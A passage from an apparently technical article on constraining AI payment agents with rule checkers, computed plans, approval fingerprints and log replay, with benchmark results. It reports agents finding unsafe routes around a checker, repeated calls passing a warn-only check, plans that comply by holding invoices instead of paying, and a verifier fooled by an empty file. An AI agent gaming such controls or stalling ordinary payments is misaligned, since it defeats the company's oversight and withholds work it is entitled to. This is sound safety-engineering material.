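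The headline success rate rises from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. If every ordinary task counts equally, the rates are lower, rising from 66.1% to 69.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. By either measure, the gain is about three to five percentage points.

Smaller models gained much more. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B went from 37.7% to 100% conformance on the retail tasks, and its success rate rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. But an ordinary task took longer, averaging 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without it.

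The 100% means that the agent followed the rules as the researchers had encoded them. An agent can do this and still fail at its tasks. With Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the airline rules in every task but completed fewer than half of the tasks. The encoded rules may also differ from the policy. The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the paper's formula for this rule accepts a refund if the payment method matches the original one or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". The formula doesn't require the card to exist, though the refund tool may check this.

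For rules that require the customer's confirmation, the researchers added a tool that only records that confirmation. If the agent calls this tool by mistake, the record contains a confirmation that the customer never gave, and a rule that requires one is satisfied. In a payment workflow, the approval must therefore come from the approval system, never from the agent's report.

Newer tests show that a checker's response to a violation also matters. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on tasks that required calling tools in a certain order, with 360 runs per model and setting. Its compliance score is the weighted share of requirements that a run satisfied. "Warn" means the checker blocks a violating call and explains why, but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. "Stop" means the checker ends the run after three violations of the same requirement.

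| Model | No enforcement | Warn | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings helped five of the seven models. Stopping gave the lowest score for three models (four according to the paper's text), because an agent that has to stop can't recover from its mistake. The warn setting isn't suitable for payments because an agent could make a forbidden payment by asking twice, though the models rarely did so. The tools were synthetic and did only simple arithmetic, so the scores may not carry over to real business systems.

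The study also shows why a company shouldn't judge an agent by its results alone. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls.

Anand and colleagues used a stricter measure for MENTOR, the share of tasks in which all five runs succeeded. These are some of the results when MENTOR sent its feedback as text:

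| Agent | Tasks | Alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | retail | 21% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | airline | 34% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | retail | 23% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | airline | 55% | 64% |
| Qwen3.6 | bank | 82% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 | bank | 0% | 76% |

Each set has only 44 to 57 tasks, and the standard errors for most of these figures are between five and eight percentage points. The gains for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the table could therefore be due to chance, but those for GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 are too large for that. Even with MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini completed only 40% of the retail tasks reliably. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it wouldn't detect a message in which an agent promises a supplier a payment that nobody has approved.

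In a contrary result from a study that Dantas and colleagues review, also based on τ-bench, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues stress that this single study needs replication. Agent-C and MENTOR may have avoided the problem because they cover whole sequences of calls and report errors to the agent, but no experiment here compares all three systems under the same conditions.

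### Binding the approval to the payment data

A computed plan guarantees that "pay" follows "approve", but it doesn't constrain the amount or the account number, because the payment model contains neither. If the manager approves 8,000 euros and the software then sends 80,000 to another account, the steps are still in the right order. This can happen if the language model reads the invoice a second time and makes a mistake, or if someone edits the supplier's record between approval and payment.

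Some run-time rules have the same gap. The approval rule in Kaptein and colleagues' framework requires only that a human approval appear among the earlier steps, so approving one invoice would also permit paying the next one in the same run. MENTOR's travel rules, by contrast, track each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

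A company can bind an approval to one payment as follows:

1. Before requesting approval, the engine saves the invoice number, supplier, account number, amount and currency in a payment record.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. A cryptographic hash function can produce one.
3. The approval system shows the manager the record next to the original invoice, and stores the decision together with the fingerprint.
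4. The payment tool accepts only a record number. It reads the account and amount from the record, recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the approved one.
5. If they match, the tool marks the approval as used and then sends the money.

The language model never passes an account number or an amount to the payment tool, so a later reading error can't change the payment. The manager needs to see the invoice as well as the record because an earlier reading error can still change the payment. In the two-signature case, both signatures must carry the same fingerprint.

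In the checker design, the rule itself must compare the data. In the style of Agent-C's rule language, it could be:

```
Before(pay(invoice=i1, account=a1, amount=m1), True,
       f:approve(invoice=i2, account=a2, amount=m2),
       output(f) == "granted" &&
       i1 == i2 && a1 == a2 && m1 == m2 &&
       state(is_unpaid(i1)) == true)
```

The last line is easy to forget, but without it the agent could pay the same invoice twice, because `Before` requires at least one matching approval earlier in the run but doesn't use it up. Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the data while it works. That is unrealistic when several clerks and agents share an accounting system, so the payment tool should make the final comparison itself, in the same operation as the payment.

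The game model doesn't need every possible amount. One additional yes/no fact, "matches", is enough, and the payment tool determines its value. The rule becomes

⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩ G (paid → verified ∧ granted ∧ matches)

Binding also means that a correction cancels an approval. If a clerk changes the account number, the engine has to create a new record, check the new account and request approval again. But if clerks can make any number of corrections, Bot can no longer guarantee that the case will close. The company can avoid this by closing the old case after a correction and opening a new one.

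For data exports, the record contains the recipient, the purpose and a fingerprint of the file. If Bot changes the file after the privacy officer approves it, the file no longer matches the recorded fingerprint and the export tool does not send it.

### Responses outside the model

Real registries and approvers sometimes give answers that the payment model doesn't contain. The engine must recognize these answers and not substitute the closest value in the model. MENTOR uses a language model to assign each free-text tool response one label from a short list, or none. A payment engine can do the same and interrupt the plan when no label fits.

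| Response | What the engine should do |
|---|---|
| The registry doesn't answer in time. | Ask again, and hand the case over after several failures. |
| The approver writes "fine, but only 6,000". | Treat the record for 8,000 as refused and hand the case over. |
| The connection fails during a payment. | Ask the bank for the payment's status. Don't send the payment again. |
| The bank accepts the transfer but holds it for review. | Hand the case over, and add this status to the model. |

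**Stopping** is safe as long as no irreversible step is under way. Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a transaction halfway can cause harm by leaving systems in an inconsistent state. For example, if the connection fails after the payment tool has marked the approval as used, the engine has no record of whether the money has left the account. It can safely query the bank for the payment's status, because the query doesn't change anything.

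**Handing over** means that the engine saves the case and waits for a person. That person might call the supplier on a number the company already has and record the account as verified. The engine can then continue, because the plan has an action for every open state, including those the engine wouldn't have reached by itself.

The rules have to permit the handover. In the payment model, Bot may hold an invoice only after a mismatch or a refusal. The modeller can add "unrecognized" as a third possible answer from the registry and the approver, and accept it as a reason to hold, so that Bot can still close every case. But if a language model decides which answers count as unrecognized, it may pass every difficult invoice to a person. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers who face too many requests may approve them without real scrutiny, so the company should monitor how often Bot hands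 invoices over.

**Replanning** requires no new computation if the response corresponds to another state in the model, because the engine only has to look up that state's action. A new kind of response, such as the bank's review, requires the modeller to extend the model and run the solver again. Until then, the affected cases should wait. A language model can suggest the extension, but if it generates the next payment step itself, the solver's guarantee no longer applies.

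The checker can also fail. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that agents then stop working. Stopping is right for payments, because a company can usually make up for a late payment more easily than it can recover a wrong one. But it can make the company miss a legal deadline. If an export agent must delete a customer's data within a month, a failed checker that blocks every action for five weeks causes a violation, so staff need a way to delete the data themselves.

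## Checking the model and the plan before and after release

Before Bot pays its first real invoice, somebody has to accept or reject the work. That person, perhaps the head of finance, usually built neither the model nor the plan. The solver has proved that this plan satisfies these formulas in this model. Anyone who signs off also accepts several assumptions that the solver didn't test:

- The formulas mean what the company's rules mean.
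- The model contains everything that people and systems can do, and Bot can really do everything the model allows it.
- Every fact comes from the right field in the right system.
- The registry and the approver always answer.
- The engine and the payment tool carry out the plan as computed.
- The solver has no bug that affects this result.

*FCP* (Shashank, 2026), a method for checking work by language models, separates *conformance* from *fidelity*. Conformance means that the work satisfies a formula, which a solver can decide. Fidelity means that the formula matches the original text. No program can decide fidelity, but one concrete example can disprove it. Five checks test most of these assumptions, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least effort.

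### Does the rule ever apply?

A rule such as "no payment without approval" is true in any model where nobody ever pays, a result researchers call vacuous. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the example "every request is acknowledged", which holds in a system that never receives a request. Vacuous results are common. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) cites a report from IBM's hardware teams that typically 20% of formulas were trivially true in the first verification runs, and that a trivially true formula always pointed to a real problem.

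Since Bot can comply with a prohibition by waiting, the reviewer should test the plan itself. The modeller deletes every Bot action that the plan doesn't choose and checks ⟨⟨⟩⟩G(paid → verified ∧ granted), which must hold on every remaining run. The modeller then replaces "verified ∧ granted" with "false", so the formula holds only if Bot never pays. This version should fail, because Bot pays when both answers are positive. If it passes, the plan never leads to a payment, and the first check doesn't show that the plan handles payments correctly.

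Each condition in the rules needs a similar test. If the modeller let the registry return only "match", every rule about mismatches would pass without ever applying. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) accepts a repaired hardware design only if the solver proves every assertion and can reach every condition of interest. Commercial model checkers now include checks for such empty passes, called vacuity checks, as standard, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), but the hand-written gates around AI agents have nothing equivalent.

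### Does the proof fail when it should?

The next check is to damage the model on purpose by removing the approver, so that nobody answers requests. The formula ⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩(ok U (closed ∧ ok)) must then become false, as it does when the approver may stay silent. If it is still true, the rule doesn't require approval, perhaps because somebody wrote only "paid → verified". This test doesn't work with the prohibition ⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩G ok, which stays true because Bot can wait.

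The modeller can then damage the plan by changing one action at a time. Bot has a turn in five of the situations the plan can lead to, and in those it could take 14 actions other than the planned ones.

| Situation | Planned action | Changes that make the proof fail | Changes that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchecked, no approval | check | pay, hold, wait | request |
| mismatched, no approval | hold | pay, wait | request |
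| verified, no approval | request | pay, hold, wait | none |
| verified, granted | pay | hold, wait | none |
| verified, refused | hold | pay, wait | none |

Twelve of the 14 changes make the proof fail. The most important is "pay" in the third row, which skips the approval step. If the proof still succeeds with that change, the reviewer should reject the work. The other two changes make Bot ask for approval of an invoice whose account it hasn't verified, which the current rules allow. If the company objects, it can add "requested → verified" to "ok", and both changes will then make the proof fail too.

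The payment tool's own checks should be tested in the same way. Hill tested a program that verifies evidence files and could refuse a file in 112 places. Hill could delete 75 of these refusals, one at a time, without any test failing. Adding tests for the four defects already found by hand raised the number of refusals under test only from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119. Testing every refusal separately raised it to 112 of 119. This is one program, measured by its own author, but a payment tool has only a few refusals, so a company can test them all.

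Watching the agent at work does not replace checking the model and the plan. Shashank put eight one-line faults into the code that guards a store's returns agent. Six had no visible effect as long as the language model followed the rules.

### Does a second program accept the plan?

The solver exports the plan as a table. A different program should read that table and check every run it allows, which is much easier than computing the plan. Under the payment plan, the model has only ten reachable states and three complete runs:

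1. check, mismatch, hold
2. check, match, request, refuse, hold
3. check, match, request, grant, pay

A reviewer can check small plans by hand. Any CTL model checker can check larger ones, because CTL can express "on all runs". This second program must read the same file that the engine will use, since an export error could swap two rows. If it rejects the plan or finds a different number of reachable states than the first program did, something is wrong.

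Solver bugs are probably the smallest risk. Shashank had a second solver repeat 1,528 proofs about program code, and it confirmed all of them. Agreement between language models about what a rule means is weaker evidence. In one of Shashank's tasks, a gift card had a 500-dollar limit and a 5-dollar bonus. Two copies of a language model translated the rules separately, and three models wrote the code. All five counted the bonus toward the limit, although the rules, read literally, did not include it. As a result, Shashank's system wrongly certified all three programs.

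Disagreement between two translations is more informative. In Shashank's hardware tests, separate translations disagreed 45 times, and every disagreement revealed a real error. The author was testing their own system, mostly on errors planted in advance, but the method takes little work to copy. Two people independently translate the text of the rule into formulas, and a solver looks for a case that only one version accepts. If the policy requires two approvals "from 10,000 euros", that case might be an invoice for exactly 10,000 euros. The owner of the policy then decides whether such an invoice needs two approvals.

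### Can the model replay past cases?

The earlier checks can't reveal an action that the modeller never knew about, so the company also needs to compare its logs of real cases with the model. This is called conformance checking. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) lists three ways to do it: testing rules one by one, replaying each case step by step, or computing *alignments*, which match a case with the closest run the model permits. It also proposes a way to protect personal data during the comparison, which matters for export logs.

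If a log contains only "check, match, pay", the closest permitted run is "check, match, request, grant, pay". The alignment matches three steps and marks "request" and "grant" as model moves. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) uses this term for steps of the model that are missing from the log. Log moves are steps in the log that the model doesn't allow.

An alignment doesn't explain the difference, so somebody has to investigate each case. *Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets* (2020) names three possible causes: people departed from the process, the modeller left out an activity, or the system didn't record one.

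The payment model deliberately includes forbidden moves, so it can replay a payment made without approval. A past case therefore fits only if the model can replay it and "ok" also holds throughout. Suppose the company replays 1,000 closed invoices, with the clerks in Bot's role, and 37 don't fit.

| Cause | Cases | What the log shows | What staff find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging error | 12 | payment before approval | The approval system recorded the time of a nightly upload. |
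| Logging error | 7 | no answer from the registry | The registry's own records show a match. |
| Missing action | 8 | new account number after verification | Clerks can edit supplier records. |
| Missing action | 3 | approval withdrawn, invoice held | Managers can revoke an approval. |
| Rule breach | 5 | payment before approval | The manager approved the invoice afterwards. |
| Rule breach | 2 | payment after a mismatch | A clerk ignored the warning. |

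In seventeen cases, payment appears to come before approval, but only five are real breaches. Staff need a second source, such as the approval system's database, to tell which cases are real. If nobody can explain a case, it should count as a breach.

The 19 logging errors still matter, because the engine may read the same faulty fields. If approvals reach it only at night, Bot will pay a day late. The 11 cases with missing actions require a change to the model, a new plan and another replay. In the corrected model, a new account number resets the bank details to unchecked. When the company replays the eight edited cases, it finds that clerks verified the new account in six and paid without a new check in the other two, which are also breaches. Once staff have corrected the log entries, 991 cases fit and nine are breaches.

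If clerks keep their access to the payment tool, they are players who can make wrong payments, so Bot cannot guarantee that no wrong payment goes out. The company must either remove that access or limit the rule to Bot's own payments.

A real audit found a similar mixture. Handler and Preslmayr (2023), in *Case Study*, describe how the City of Vienna's Court of Audit examined purchasing at Wiener Stadtwerke, a large infrastructure group. Fluxicon's *Case Study* (2023) reports that 1.4% of the cases consisted only of an order and looked like undocumented cancellations. In about 7%, the invoice came before the order, which indicated that some employees had bought things without authorization.

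Bruni's *Conformance checking* describes the share of cases that fit as a common overall measure. It's a poor basis for acceptance, because a model can reach 96.3% and still lack the action that sends money to an unverified account, and a model that allowed every step in any order would reach 100%. Rare actions can also be absent from the log. If an action occurs in one case out of 1,000 on average, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 cases contain no example of it. The company should therefore replay every case it has. *The case for process mining in auditing* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2013) lists using the full population, rather than a sample, among the main advantages of process mining.

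*Declarative Guideline Conformance Checking of Clinical Treatments* (2022) points out that standard conformance checking covers only the order of steps. If the rules depend on amounts or deadlines, the replay has to test the amounts or deadlines separately.

### Does Bot finish ordinary cases?

A plan can obey every prohibition by holding invoices instead of paying them. To test for this, the company runs the engine in a test system on the recorded replies from past cases and counts the invoices paid and held. Suppose clerks correctly paid 930 of the 991 fitting invoices (again an invented number). Bot should pay the same 930. If it pays only 700 and holds the rest, the reviewer should reject the plan, even if every hold was permitted.

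The test should use the original replies, such as "fine, go ahead", and not just the labels "granted" and "refused". Otherwise it won't show how many ordinary approvals the language model fails to recognize.

Elkoussy and Perez saw a similar problem with refusals when they told language models to answer questions about software only from retrieved evidence. A refusal makes no claims, so it satisfies this rule automatically. For Gemma-4-31B, the share of answers that met the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but only 3.4% of all answers both met the rule and were correct. A better measure is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule, which Dantas and colleagues call the safe success rate.

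After release, the company should keep replaying new cases, for example every week. If Bot takes an action that isn't in its plan, the engine has a fault. If another player does something the model doesn't allow, the model has a gap.

### Changes that require a new proof

A proof covers only the model the solver used. These changes make it out of date:

| Change | Payment example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
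| Tool | The payment tool can now pay in instalments. | Add the action and compute a new plan. |
| Permission | Clerks may now edit account numbers. | Give the action to a player outside the brackets. |
| Rule | The limit for a second approval falls from 10,000 to 5,000 euros. | Change the model and check the cases still open. |
| Approver role | Ana stands in for Ben during his holiday. | Give Ana his actions and recheck dual approval. |
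| Deadline | The approval system no longer records silence as a refusal. | Let the approver wait, which makes the completion formula false. |

The company should repeat the five checks after each change, without relying on somebody to remember. It can store a fingerprint of the tool list, permissions, rules and roles with the proof, and have the engine refuse new cases when the current fingerprint differs. In the engine design, changing the language model doesn't require a new proof, but the company should retest how accurately the new model reads invoices.

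If the limit falls to 5,000 euros while an invoice for 8,000 has one approval, that open case is now partway through a different workflow. The formula must therefore be true in the current state of every open case, as well as in the starting state. Comparing the old and new plans also helps. Shashank treats the old version of a program as the specification for everything a change wasn't supposed to affect. By the same logic, the plans for invoices under 5,000 euros should be identical before and after the change.

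### The record for an auditor

An auditor who arrives a year later needs to be able to repeat the work. The company should keep:

- the model, the formulas, the exact text of each rule, and the names of the people who approved each translation;
- the solver's name, version and settings, the exported plan, and the second program's result;
- the deliberate faults, including those that didn't make the proof fail and why the company accepted them;
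- the replayed log, the number of cases, and the evidence for how staff classified each misfit;
- for every live case, each action with its time, the player, the state before it, the plan version and the fingerprint of the payment record.

Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi argue in *Internal Auditing and Process Mining* that event logs are valuable because a system records them automatically and independently of the person under audit. For Bot, this means the record must take payment confirmations from the bank, just as it takes approvals from the approval system.

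The auditor's tools can also report success without checking anything. An outside engineer defeated Hill's verifier by replacing an evidence file with one containing only "null". The program compared the claimed results with nothing, found no differences and reported success. A replay report should therefore always give the number of cases examined, because an empty log also produces "no deviations".

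### When the method is worth the effort

The method suits workflows with irreversible actions, few steps, stable rules and facts that the agent can observe. Mistakes must also be serious enough to justify the modelling. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Every rule change requires another round of checks, and plans are harder to compute when the agent cannot observe some of the facts.

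Even when all four conditions hold, a simpler option may be enough. The simplest is fixed permissions. If Bot only prepares payments and an employee releases them, the company can remove Bot's payment tool and needs no plan to stop it from paying. But the employee then has to release every payment, and may stop checking closely after the first few hundred.

GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes a live service with a similar division of work, which the payment company tested in a program run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. An agent discusses a donation to the charity Trussell in a chat, and the donor then authorizes the payment in a GoCardless checkout. GoCardless argues for learning from real payments rather than specifying everything in advance, because agents don't respond the same way each time. This argument is reasonable for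 Direct Debits, which donors can cancel at any time and which come with a guarantee, but it is much weaker for a bank transfer to a fraudster. The report is the company's own account, and the regulator plans to publish its evaluation in early 2027.

The other alternative is to write the workflow by hand. The payment plan has only three possible runs, and a competent engineer could write it in an afternoon without a solver. In Shashank's returns agent, a hand-written guard of 91 lines enforced eight of nine rules whatever the language model proposed, and it broke the ninth only because that rule contradicted another. A model checker established this, so a company can write the workflow by hand and still get a proof. Its engineers also already know how to read and repair ordinary code. For a single approver and a single registry, a hand-written workflow is probably the best choice.

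Computing the plan is worthwhile when there are too many runs for people to list, or when rules interact in ways that are easy to miss, as they did when the director signed first.

| Situation | Sensible choice |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't need to take the irreversible step itself. | fixed permissions |
| Staff can list every run, and the rules don't interact. | hand-written workflow, ideally with a model checker |
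| Several people can refuse, revoke or fail to answer, and the order of steps matters. | computed plan |
| Tasks vary too much to model, or rules change every week. | run-time checks, with a person releasing irreversible steps |
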